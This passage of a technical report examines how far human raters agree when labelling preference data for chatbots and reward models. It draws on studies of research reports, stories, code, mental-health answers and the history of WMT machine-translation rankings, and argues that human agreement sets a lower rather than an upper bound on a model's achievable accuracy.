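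To compare two groups, Wong and colleagues define a cross-kappa. It has the usual form, one minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement, but it compares only labels from different groups. Cross-kappa can be low because the groups have different views or because each group is inconsistent. To separate these causes, they divide it by the geometric mean of the two groups' own kappas:

normalized cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa of group 1 × kappa of group 2)

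A value near 1 means that the groups differ no more than two samples from the same population would.

| Emotion and cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

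For contentment, raters within each city agreed fairly well, but one city's choices did not help predict the other's. For awe, the cross-kappa was low mostly because raters within each city agreed so little.

The same calculation can be used to compare researchers with hired raters. In the 2019 OpenAI project by Ziegler and colleagues, the normalized figure is about 0.87 for positive tone and 0.47 for summaries. These estimates are rough because they come from at most 100 queries per task, but they fit the earlier conclusion that the hired raters judged tone much as the researchers did and applied a different standard to summaries.

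Cross-kappa can even give a minimum for agreement among the original raters when a dataset has only one label per pair. When de Langis and colleagues relabeled part of Anthropic's data, their own raters had an alpha of 0.25 and matched the original labels 59% of the time, which is a cross-kappa of about 0.18. A normalized cross-kappa can't exceed 1, apart from sampling error, so the original raters' kappa must be at least 0.18² / 0.25, or about 0.13, if the 59% comes from comparing individual labels. That corresponds to raw agreement of about 56%. The true figure could be much higher if the two groups had different tastes. Finding out would require second labels from people recruited and instructed like the original raters.

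## On which tasks and qualities do raters agree least?

Raters usually agree least on matters of taste, such as which of two reports about art is better or how many comments a program should have. But agreement also depends on how much the answers differ in quality and whether the raters share a standard, and either can matter more than the subject. In studies of story writing, for example, agreement ranges from very low to fairly high.

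### Research reports by topic

Lv and colleagues' data are good for comparing subject areas because all the raters came from one pool of 16 people, each with at least a master's degree. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 overall, with a 95% interval of 0.412 to 0.444. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from kappa, assuming that raters choose each side equally often.

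| Topic | Fleiss' kappa | Two raters agree | Three raters all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% | 63% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% | 61% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% | 53% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% | 51% |

Lv and colleagues say raters agree more on law and science because claims in those fields are easier to verify, while judgments about the arts are more subjective. The difference is probably real. If a topic had 300 pairs, the margin of error on its kappa would be about 0.07, and law and arts are 0.155 apart. But these two topics have the highest and lowest kappas of at least 11, so the true difference may be somewhat smaller.

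The study's design rules out some other explanations. Every rater had to match the researchers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs, and raters could not call a tie. When two reports had different strengths, raters followed a fixed order of priorities that put answering the question first and coherence last.

However, Lv and colleagues don't say how much the paired reports differed in quality. They generated several reports per question and kept the best two. If the quality gap between those two was usually larger in law than in the arts, raters would agree more about law even if they judged both subjects equally well. The raters' knowledge probably varied by topic too, although they could skip pairs outside their expertise.

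### Stories with large and small differences

Agreement depends on more than subjectivity, or we would expect raters to agree even less about fiction than about reports on the arts. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three raters compared stories by a trained model with stories by the model it was based on. Any two of them chose the same overall winner 76.8% to 84.8% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.548, higher than for the law reports. If there were no ties, these figures imply that one model received roughly two thirds of the votes, so the raters were probably judging a fairly clear improvement.

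*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) reports a kappa of only 0.180 among raters judging which of two story continuations had the better plot. The test was deliberately hard, since both continuations came from the same model. The model reasoned before writing one of them, but it had not been trained to reason for this task.

Studies can get opposite results for the same quality. Raters in that study agreed least about language, while raters in *Frankentext* (2025) agreed most about it, with a coefficient of 0.81. *Frankentext* compared ordinary stories with stories stitched together from random text fragments, which may have made the prose noticeably different. Each study had only three raters and 20 pairs, so its ranking of the qualities is very uncertain.

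AI judges showed a similar pattern in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026). They agreed most when comparing clearly different models, such as GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o, and least when comparing two neighboring sizes of Qwen3. The type of prompt had little effect on agreement.

### Experts who want different code

Raters who want different things can disagree even when the answers differ greatly. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 people with software engineering experience and computer science degrees compared 2,944 pairs of Python programs. Both programs in a pair solved the same problem but differed in one respect, such as the number of comments. Three experts judged each pair on a six-point scale with no midpoint.

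| What differed between the programs | Average gap between two experts, in points |
|---|---|
| Comments | 1.93 |
| Modularity (division into separate functions) | 1.81 |
| Computational complexity (how time and memory use grow with the input) | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |

Two people who each picked one of the six grades at random would differ by 1.94 points on average. On comments, then, one expert's preference could hardly be predicted from another's. This comparison is rough because it assumes that raters use all six grades equally often. Mokhova and colleagues chose not to report an agreement coefficient because they were studying preferences that have no correct answer.

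Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Before the study, every expert had to correctly pick the program with more comments, more modularity or greater complexity in all eight test pairs. The task also told them how the two programs differed, but they still disagreed on whether the difference was an improvement.

The disagreement about complexity is more surprising, but which program is more efficient can depend on the situation. One program may be faster on typical inputs and another in the worst case, and the task didn't specify which mattered. When Mokhova and colleagues examined 20 pairs on which an expert disagreed with OpenAI's GPT-5, they found that the model's judgments and those of some experts relied on assumptions not stated in the problem.

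A developer can settle some of these questions by making a rule. For HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, NVIDIA told raters to check that code had enough comments and followed established style. That should raise agreement, but the labels then reflect NVIDIA's guidelines as well as what programmers would choose for themselves.

### Why raters disagree about chatbot answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref as 10,461 pairs, each labeled by two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers.

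On 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters favored different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for the unfiltered HelpSteer2 data.

Part of the difference in divergence comes from the number of raters, since each additional rater is another chance for dissent. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three raters will split on 48% of such pairs and four raters on 59%, an increase of about a quarter. But the divergence rate in MultiPref is more than 60% higher than in HelpSteer2, where most pairs probably had three raters. Kappa, which doesn't rise or fall systematically with the number of raters, was also lower for MultiPref.

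The researchers developed ten categories of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then independently coded another 50 pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
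| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level of the answer | 10% | 10% |
| Errors and similar defects | 14% | 24% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |

In one underspecified prompt, a user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, while the other began to act like one. In an example about length, a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long.

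These frequencies are rough, because with 50 to 100 pairs, a figure near 40% has a margin of error of 10 to 14 points. The three researchers also didn't always agree on the causes. Kappa for assigning exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Alpha, which also counts partial matches, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

The refusal rows still show how much the choice of prompts matters. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, so its raters often had to choose between two refusals. HelpSteer2's prompts came mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. Adding harmful requests to a dataset can therefore lower its agreement, even if the same people judge the same ordinary questions as before.

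MultiPref has a smaller share of disagreements over errors, 14% against 24%, but a gap of that size could easily be chance in samples this small, so it may not be due to MultiPref's use of experts. A better test would use MultiPref alone and compare agreement between the two experts with agreement between the two crowdworkers on the same pairs. The published kappa of 0.268 combines all four raters, so it can't be used for this comparison.

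### Qualities with little variation

HelpSteer2's raters also scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The table shows kappas from the start of the project (initial) and from the filtered dataset (final), along with the standard deviation of the final scores across answers.

| Quality | Initial weighted kappa | Final weighted kappa | Standard deviation | Mean squared gap between two raters |
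|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Coherence had the lowest initial kappa, but that doesn't show that raters differed on it most. Nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average final score of 3.64 out of 4, and kappa can be low when scores vary little, even if raters rarely disagree. The qualities rank in almost the same order by initial kappa as by the standard deviation of their scores.

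Published figures are enough to check this. If two raters use the scale in the same way, weighted kappa with quadratic weights compares their mean squared gap with twice the variance of the scores, so

mean squared gap = 2 × (standard deviation)² × (1 − weighted kappa)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the final scores. The gap is smallest for coherence, even though its kappa is only about half that of helpfulness. If the standard deviations describe averages of three ratings, which vary less than single ratings, the gap would be about 0.78 for both helpfulness and coherence. Wang and colleagues also filtered on helpfulness, which reduced the helpfulness gap in particular. If the initial scores had varied as much as the final ones, the initial gap would have been about 1.7 for helpfulness and 0.7 for coherence.

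Raw agreement is an even simpler check when a study reports it. Suppose two raters give the same coherence score to 80% of answers and differ by one point on the rest. If they use only the top two grades, each giving a 4 to 80% of answers and a 3 to the others, weighted kappa is 0.38. If they spread their scores evenly over all five grades, it is 0.95. *Frankentext* likewise reports low Fleiss' kappa despite raw agreement of 67% to 97% when people scored single stories, and attributes the low kappa to unbalanced labels.

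The low kappa for coherence still means one rater's score is a poor predictor of which answers another would find more coherent. To teach a model about coherence, a developer would need to include more incoherent answers in the dataset.

A narrow spread of ratings can also lower kappa in a way that looks like an effect of subject. HelpSteer3-Preference reports weighted kappas of 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for prompts in languages other than English. The multilingual preferences varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.70 against 2.04 for general prompts. By the same formula, the mean squared gap between raters is about 0.83 for multilingual pairs, 0.87 for general prompts and 0.76 for code. The multilingual raters therefore differed slightly less than the general ones, despite their lower kappa.

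We also can't tell much about the specialist raters' expertise from these subsets, because NVIDIA had already discarded the largest disagreements in all of them. A different company, Translated, managed the multilingual raters. Wang and colleagues suggest that these raters may have preferred milder grades or that the prompts were easier.

A pooled coefficient for several qualities can be higher than the average of the separate ones. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 for the scores on all qualities together, which was above the average for single qualities. If answers generally score high on one quality and low on another, raters' agreement about that difference counts toward the pooled coefficient. A pooled figure from one study is therefore not comparable with a figure for a single quality from another.

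### Psychiatrists judging safety

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examines whether trained raters agree about safety. Three psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practicing with the rating scales and discussing their differences. They then scored 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health on eight qualities, each from 1 to 5.

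Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 and was lowest for boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer explained an AI's limits. Krippendorff's alpha for that quality was −0.203.

One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 for boundaries and said in an interview that only answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional, earned a high grade. Another accepted any answer that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the second gave a 4.

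A constant difference in strictness can make alpha negative, even when raters don't rank the answers in opposite orders. If three raters each gave every answer the same grade, and no two raters used the same grade, alpha would be about −0.5. Asking the psychiatrists to compare two answers would remove the difference in strictness but wouldn't create agreement, because the strictest one would have seen most pairs as equal on boundaries.

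The study also found more disagreement about answers on suicide than about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). On average, ratings were 0.598 points from the three psychiatrists' mean for suicide and 0.461 points for ADHD. The difference of 0.137 points on a five-point scale is statistically significant but small (95% interval 0.024 to 0.256). Jafari and colleagues attribute the difference to different tolerances for risk and different views on how directive a chatbot should be.

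Clinicians can agree much more on the same subject. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), they rated conversations about suicide risk on a structured form, with an inter-rater reliability of about 0.77. They marked whether the chatbot's behavior was best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful, which may have left less room for personal standards. The conversations probably varied more in quality too. An AI judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, and 28% of its ratings were best practice while 22% were high potential for harm. In the psychiatrists' study, by contrast, harm scores may have bunched together, since one psychiatrist's average severity score was 4.73 out of 5.

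### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Developers often prefer comparisons to scores because they expect choosing to be easier for people. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 examples from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Thirty-three graduate students scored single answers from 1 to 5. At a different time, the same students compared the two answers to each prompt, with ties allowed, and marked how much better their choice was. Two students judged each example in both formats.

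| | Single scores | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the grades given | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Weighted kappa on the preferred answer | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Both students reach the same verdict | 54% | 59% |
| One student prefers an answer, the other has a tie | 32% | 22% |
| Students prefer different answers | 14% | 19% |

For single scores, the preferred answer is the one with the higher score. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's strict and lenient agreement rates. Students gave more matching verdicts when they compared answers directly, but also more opposite ones, because they were less likely to disagree about whether there was a tie. Agreement corrected for chance was practically the same in both formats.

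The higher kappa for single scores in the first row includes agreement that doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same prompt. For example, two students can agree that both answers to one prompt are bad and both answers to another are good, which raises kappa for single scores. When Dsouza and Kovatchev turned the scores into preferences, kappa fell from 0.48 to 0.38. The lower figure is the relevant one for a developer who plans to train a reward model on comparisons.

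HelpSteer2 provides some evidence that raters agree more when they compare responses directly. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the direct comparisons before filtering and 0.389 for the preferences that Zhang and colleagues inferred from scores. But the direct comparison scale had no midpoint, which pushes labels apart and can raise weighted kappa by itself.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that a student's scores and direct choice agreed on only 60% of examples. They conclude that the two tasks may measure different things, but they didn't have anyone repeat the same task. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their choices, so ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the mismatch.

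The same problem affects their finding that different examples were ambiguous in each format. They called an example ambiguous if the two students' ratings were at least three points apart, which happened for 9.8% of single scores and 13% of graded comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous examples was 0.25, where 1 would mean the sets were identical. Unrelated sets would have an overlap of about 0.11 to 0.15, so some examples do seem to be harder in both formats. With only two students per example, whether they disagree this much is partly luck. A developer who wants to know which pairs are truly disputed needs more raters for each pair, including some who repeat the task in the same format.

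## What did machine translation rankings show about low agreement?

Machine translation researchers collected comparison labels on a large scale years before anyone trained chatbots on them. At the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual competition, research groups submit systems that translate the same sentences, and people judge the output. From 2007 to 2016, raters ranked the translations. They agreed with each other only modestly and often contradicted themselves, but the organizers could still tell most good systems from bad ones by averaging thousands of labels. Averaging worked poorly when systems were nearly equal, and it can't remove a bias that raters share.

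### From scores to rankings

WMT's raters originally scored each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency (how natural the language is) and adequacy (how much of the meaning it keeps). In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) point out that nobody had told raters how many errors separate one grade from the next, and that many seemed to use the scores only to rank translations. So the organizers tried asking for rankings directly. Raters saw a sentence, a human translation for reference and up to five machine translations, which they ranked from best to worst, with ties allowed. The organizers then split each ranking into pairs, so that five translations gave ten pairs. In each pair, the first translation was better than the second, worse or tied.

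In another new task, raters ranked translations of short phrases within a sentence. More than 100 people took part in the evaluation, and some items came up twice for the same person.

| Task | Two raters agree | Kappa | Rater agrees with self | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | 40.0% | 0.250 | 63.0% | 0.537 |
| Adequacy score | 38.0% | 0.226 | 57.4% | 0.468 |
| Fluency scores turned into rankings | 52.0% | 0.281 | 69.0% | 0.535 |
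| Adequacy scores turned into rankings | 53.8% | 0.307 | 69.6% | 0.544 |
| Sentence ranking | 58.2% | 0.373 | 74.9% | 0.623 |
| Phrase ranking | 69.3% | 0.540 | 82.5% | 0.738 |

Much of the gap in raw agreement between scores and rankings arises because raters had five options when scoring and three when ranking. It is fairer to compare direct rankings with rankings derived from scores, and on that comparison, asking raters to rank directly raised kappa by only 0.07 to 0.09. Ranking was also faster, at 20 seconds per sentence instead of 26. Agreement was highest and judgments were fastest for phrases, perhaps because a few words give raters less to judge. The phrase figures leave out identical translations, which would have raised kappa to 0.566.

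Raters contradicted themselves on 25.1% of repeated sentence comparisons and each other on 41.8% of shared ones. If the repeated comparisons were as hard as the shared ones and raters had forgotten their first answers, then raters' own inconsistency explains about 60% of the disagreement between them, and lasting differences in what they wanted explain the rest. If raters remembered some answers, the share due to inconsistency is higher. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) also stress that the same judge often answers differently when shown the same two translations again.

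### Ten years of kappas

The table shows average kappas for sentence rankings and the figures for three translation directions. The 2010 row comes from *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011), and the later rows come from *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016).

| Year | Two raters | Rater with self | Czech to English | English to Czech | German to English |
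|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.373 | 0.623 | – | – | – |
| 2010 | 0.487 | 0.633 | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.492 |
| 2012 | 0.330 | 0.407 | 0.311 | 0.359 | 0.385 |
| 2013 | 0.260 | 0.479 | 0.244 | 0.168 | 0.299 |
| 2014 | 0.367 | 0.522 | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.368 |
| 2015 | 0.405 | 0.595 | 0.458 | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| 2016 | 0.357 | 0.529 | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.475 |

The lowest averages are from 2012 and 2013, when the organizers mixed labels from researchers and crowdworkers. From 2014 they used only researchers' labels. Crowdworkers probably lowered the averages. Hopkins and May (2013) report in *Models of Translation Competitions* that specialists in the 2010 evaluation agreed on 65.8% of comparisons and crowdworkers on only 46.6%.

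The 2010 figure is high partly because the organizers hid the human reference translation among the system outputs. Raters almost always preferred it, which made those comparisons easy. Without those comparisons, kappa for 2010 falls from 0.487 to 0.439. WMT stopped including references in 2012.

Kappa for Czech to English fell from 0.458 in 2015 to 0.244 in 2016. The 2016 organizers point out that there were more raters and labels than before, and that several systems were very similar in quality. More labels make the estimate of kappa more precise but don't lower it. The similar systems are a better explanation, because they produce many near-ties, and seven of the 12 systems ended up in a single tied group.

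Long sentences were another source of disagreement. With the references left out, the 2010 raters reached reasonable agreement only on sentences of up to about ten words, but the median sentence had 20 words.

### The dispute over expected agreement

In 2007 and 2010, the organizers assumed that better, worse and tied were equally likely by chance, which sets expected agreement at one third. They called the resulting statistic kappa, but it is the one this report calls S.

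Bojar and colleagues objected that even a person who clicked at random wouldn't produce a tie a third of the time. Each translation gets one of five ranks, so two random ranks match in 5 of 25 combinations, or 20%. Better and worse each have a probability of 40%, so expected agreement is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36.

They preferred to go further and estimate expected agreement from the actual labels, as Scott's pi does. Raters had marked 16.8% of the pairs as ties, which gives an expected agreement of 0.374. The middle kappa in the table below is calculated from their figures.

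| Assumption about chance | Share of ties | Expected agreement | Kappa for 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equally likely outcomes | 33.3% | 0.333 | 0.487 |
| Random clicks on five ranks | 20% | 0.360 | 0.466 |
| Shares in the actual labels | 16.8% | 0.374 | 0.454 |

The difference is small, as Bojar and colleagues acknowledge. It matters more for individual raters, because some call far more ties than others. Suppose two raters each call 70% of pairs ties, split the rest evenly, and agree on 65.8%. Their kappa is 0.487 using the fixed value for expected agreement, but 0.26 using the value of 0.535 calculated from their own labels.

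The 2016 findings estimate expected agreement from the labels, so the 2007 and 2010 rows in the table of yearly kappas are slightly too high by comparison. With that method and without the references, the 2010 figure is 0.403, almost the same as 2015's 0.405. Much of the apparent decline after 2010 therefore comes from changes in how WMT set up the comparisons and calculated kappa.

### How many labels separate two systems?

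Random errors shrink a system's lead but don't reverse it. Suppose careful raters would prefer system X's translation to system Y's on 55% of sentences. If 60% of all labels were coin flips, X's win rate would fall to 50% + 0.4 × 5 points = 52%. X would still be ahead, but it would take many more labels to detect the lead.

With 2,400 independent labels, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near 50% is two points. That isn't quite enough, because the observed win rate will fall below 52% about half the time, and the interval will then include 50%. To have an 80% chance of showing that X is better, the organizers would need about

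(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 4,900 labels

Here 1.96 sets the 95% confidence level, 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detecting the difference, and 0.02 is the distance from an even split. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780 labels, and a 60% win rate takes about 200. If raters call ties on 17% of pairs and the analyst ignores those pairs, the required number of labels rises from 4,900 to about 5,900. The ten pairs from one ranking aren't independent, which raises the number further.

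Agreement beyond chance can be almost zero in such a contest. If every rater has a 52% chance of picking system X on each sentence, two raters agree 50.08% of the time. Yet 4,900 labels will usually be enough to identify the better system.

WMT rarely had that many comparisons for any two systems. The 2010 English-to-Czech competition had 13,538 comparisons among 18 competitors, counting the reference translation. That is an average of 88 comparisons for each of the 153 possible pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points.

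One of those matchups shows how unclear the result could be. CU-TectoMT beat CU-Bojar 37 times, lost 29 times and tied 15 times, but had a lower official score. Bojar and colleagues had six people, including the main author of each system, compare the two systems again on the 63 sentences involved, without telling them which system produced each translation. Across all six, CU-Bojar won 125 judgments and CU-TectoMT won 118. In the other 135, people called both translations fine or both wrong. Fleiss' kappa was 0.394, and all six gave the same label on only 24% of sentences.

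The two authors agreed on 35 of the 63 sentences and chose opposite winners on only two. In most of the other disagreements, one author rejected both translations while the other picked a winner. Their agreement was low mostly because they differed on how bad a translation had to be before it was not worth ranking, and that kind of disagreement does little to favor either system.

When raters share an error that favors one side, adding more of them only makes the mistake look more certain. In one of the 63 sentences, the English text said that the company FCC had awarded a tunnel contract, while the Czech reference said that FCC had received it. Three raters relied on the English and called both machine translations fine, while the other three relied on the reference and called both wrong. If all six had trusted the reference, they would have agreed perfectly on rejecting two faithful translations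 of the English sentence.

### When no order fits the labels

The organizers also had to turn thousands of comparisons into one ranking. Their official score was at first the share of comparisons in which a system won or tied, which rewarded systems for being similar to others. Hopkins and May give an example with two equally good systems, A and B, that each win a third of their comparisons and tie another third, so both score 2/3. If someone enters a copy of B, B always ties with the copy, so B's score rises to 5/6 although its translations haven't changed.

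Bojar and colleagues proposed dropping ties and scoring each system by its wins divided by its wins plus losses. Lopez (2012) objected in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order* that a system could still gain from being drawn against weak opponents more often. He instead looked for the order that contradicts the head-to-head results as little as possible. If 40 raters prefer A to B and 35 prefer B to A, any order that puts B above A gets a penalty of five, the difference between the two counts.

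Sometimes every possible ranking contradicts at least one pairwise result, because system A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Lopez found such cycles in 16 of 25 competitions from 2010 and 2011. All but one of the cycle-free competitions were between combinations of systems and had few entrants. The worst case was French to English in 2010, where the best order of the 24 systems contradicted 61 votes and the official order contradicted 107. Lopez concluded that there was "simply no sensible way" to put those systems in a total order.

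Cycles can appear even when raters judge coherently. If three systems are equally good and each head-to-head result is a coin flip, a quarter of the possible outcomes are cycles. A set of 24 systems has 2,024 groups of three, so a few cycles are almost certain if some systems are close. Lopez's advice to reconsider total orders is still sound, because the data often can't support them.

His evidence that his own method is better is weaker, because the method chooses the ranking that goes against the fewest votes, and no other ranking could do better on that count. Across all 25 competitions, its rankings went against 396 votes, compared with 1,140 for the official score and 979 for the version without ties.

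### Testing a ranking on new labels

Hopkins and May suggested a fairer test, which is how well a method predicts labels that weren't used to fit it. In their best model, each system has an average ability, and the quality of its translations varies around that average. Raters perceive quality with some error and call a tie if the two translations seem close enough. The model is related to Bradley-Terry but also allows ties. It estimates all the abilities together, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more.

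Several of Hopkins and May's models stopped improving much after about 1,000 comparisons per competition. Accuracy can level off well before there are the 4,900 labels needed to detect a 52% win rate, because a model that predicts 50% when the truth is 52% loses almost no accuracy, even though it doesn't identify the better system. In the 2011 English-to-Czech competition, the model rated three systems so close together that, according to Hopkins and May, any order among them was essentially arbitrary. Lopez had criticized the official ranking partly for how it ordered those three.

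The model also worked well with noisy labels. When Hopkins and May trained it on the crowdworkers' labels from 2010, it predicted the specialists' labels almost as well as a simpler model trained on labels from the specialists.

Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, adapted TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to rate players of online games. TrueSkill changes a system's rating more after a surprising result, and it can choose which systems to compare next. The researchers had it favor close matchups, since confirming again that a very good system beats a very bad one adds little. This should lower agreement, because more pairs will be near-ties. On the 2013 French-to-English data, for which the organizers had used about 80,000 comparisons, TrueSkill put the 13 systems in the same order after 1,000 comparisons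 as after 25,000. The additional comparisons narrowed the uncertainty enough to separate the systems into groups.

Individual labels remained hard to predict. Given only the names of the two systems, the best predictions matched a rater's label (better, worse or tied) about 50% of the time. Even choosing the most common label for each pair of systems would have been right only 52.5% of the time. A dataset can therefore yield a stable ranking even when its individual labels are hard to predict.

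WMT used TrueSkill for its official rankings from 2014. By 2016, the organizers were using 1,000 bootstrap samples to find each system's range of ranks and treating systems with overlapping ranges as tied. With 569,287 comparisons, they could divide the systems into groups that averaged about two systems each.

### What replaced rankings

In 2016, WMT also tried direct assessment, based on work that Graham and colleagues had begun publishing in 2013. Raters saw one translation at a time, so its score no longer depended on which others were on the screen. They used a slider to mark how well the translation expressed the meaning of the reference, and the software recorded the mark as a score from 0 to 100. The organizers then rescaled each rater's scores by that rater's average and spread to remove differences in strictness.

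The organizers tested whether crowdworkers could recognize damaged translations instead of reporting kappa, which is designed for separate categories and doesn't suit a 100-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation would have worked on that scale. For the test, software replaced part of some translations with random words, and the organizers kept only workers who scored the damaged versions significantly lower. Of the 1,307 people who judged meaning, 735 passed.

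This test is better than agreement at catching workers who give every translation a similar score. But it only shows that workers can spot gross errors, and good systems seldom differ so obviously. The organizers also report that 98% of the workers who passed showed no significant difference between their first and second scores for repeated translations. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because a worker whose scores varied randomly would also show no significant difference.

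Direct assessment became WMT's official method in 2017. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark each translation error and classify its type and severity, a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The professionals' ranking of systems differed substantially from the one based on crowdworkers' scores, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. The crowdworkers' ranking averaged so many labels that random noise is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The crowdworkers probably missed errors that the professionals noticed.

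WMT has since moved to professional evaluators. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a human evaluation of 60 systems in about half of the task's 30 language combinations. For most of these, professionals used Error Span Annotation, in which a person marks faulty passages and how serious they are, then gives an overall score from 0 to 100. Two combinations were evaluated with MQM. The Error Span data include two sets of annotations per translation, so anyone can calculate agreement.

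Marking errors first gives raters a shared basis for their scores, but it hasn't eliminated low agreement. In *Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments*, from the same conference, Kim (2025) was still looking for the sources of low agreement when people judge whole documents.

Automatic metrics give the same translation the same score every time. But the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favor systems that generate several translations and use a quality metric to choose among them. It considers human evaluation more reliable, even though human raters disagree.

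### What carries over to preference data

A developer who wants to know which of two chatbots people prefer faces the same problem as WMT. Labels with low agreement can still rank the chatbots, because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of prompts. The developer needs more labels when the difference between the chatbots is smaller, and should report a tie when the data can't separate them. WMT's practice of repeating some items for the same rater is also worth copying.

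In 2013, WMT had about 80,000 comparisons for estimating the abilities of 13 French-to-English systems. A preference dataset of the same size, by contrast, might have 80,000 different pairs with one label each. A reward model has to learn which answer is better in each pair, with no second label to correct a mistaken one.

The model can still average out random errors across pairs whose answers differ in the same way, so the same error rate can be harmless for common differences and damaging for rare ones. If raters usually prefer the answer without an arithmetic error, and thousands of pairs contain one, a few careless labels will do little harm. But when only three pairs depend on a particular drug interaction, one wrong label makes a third of the evidence wrong.

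## Does human agreement limit how accurate a model can be?

A reward model that averages out random errors can predict raters' labels better than the raters can predict each other's. Many researchers still treat human agreement as the limit on a model's accuracy. Lv and colleagues, for example, call the 71.4% agreement among their experts a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the experts' labels.

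Human agreement is closer to a lower limit on an ideal model's accuracy than an upper one. If raters judge independently, such a model would at worst match their agreement rate, and the most it could achieve is often about ten points higher.

### Always picking the popular answer

Suppose 80% of raters prefer the first answer in a pair. Two raters chosen at random agree 68% of the time, but a model that always picks the first answer matches a new rater 80% of the time. The model's rate is higher because it always picks the majority's answer, while either rater may prefer the other one.

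In general, the best possible accuracy on a pair is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The chance that two raters agree, p² + (1 − p)², is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't exceed the larger of them. Over a whole dataset,

best accuracy = ½ + the mean distance of p from ½

Raw agreement A depends on the mean of the squared distance instead. The square of a mean is never more than the mean of the squares, which gives the upper limit in

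A ≤ best accuracy ≤ ½ + √((A − ½) / 2)

| Raw agreement | Best accuracy on one rater's label |
|---|---|
| 60% | 60–72% |
| 65% | 65–77% |
| 72% | 72–83% |
| 80% | 80–89% |

The two imaginary datasets with 72% agreement from the discussion of near-ties give the lowest and highest accuracy a perfect model could reach at that level of agreement. In the first, raters are unanimous on 44% of pairs and flip coins on the rest, so the model gets all of the unanimous pairs and half of the others right, or 72% overall. In the second, raters split 83–17 on every pair, so the model gets 83% right. Real datasets fall in between. For OpenAI's summary data, the fitted mixture of coin flips and clearer pairs gives a best accuracy of about 80%.

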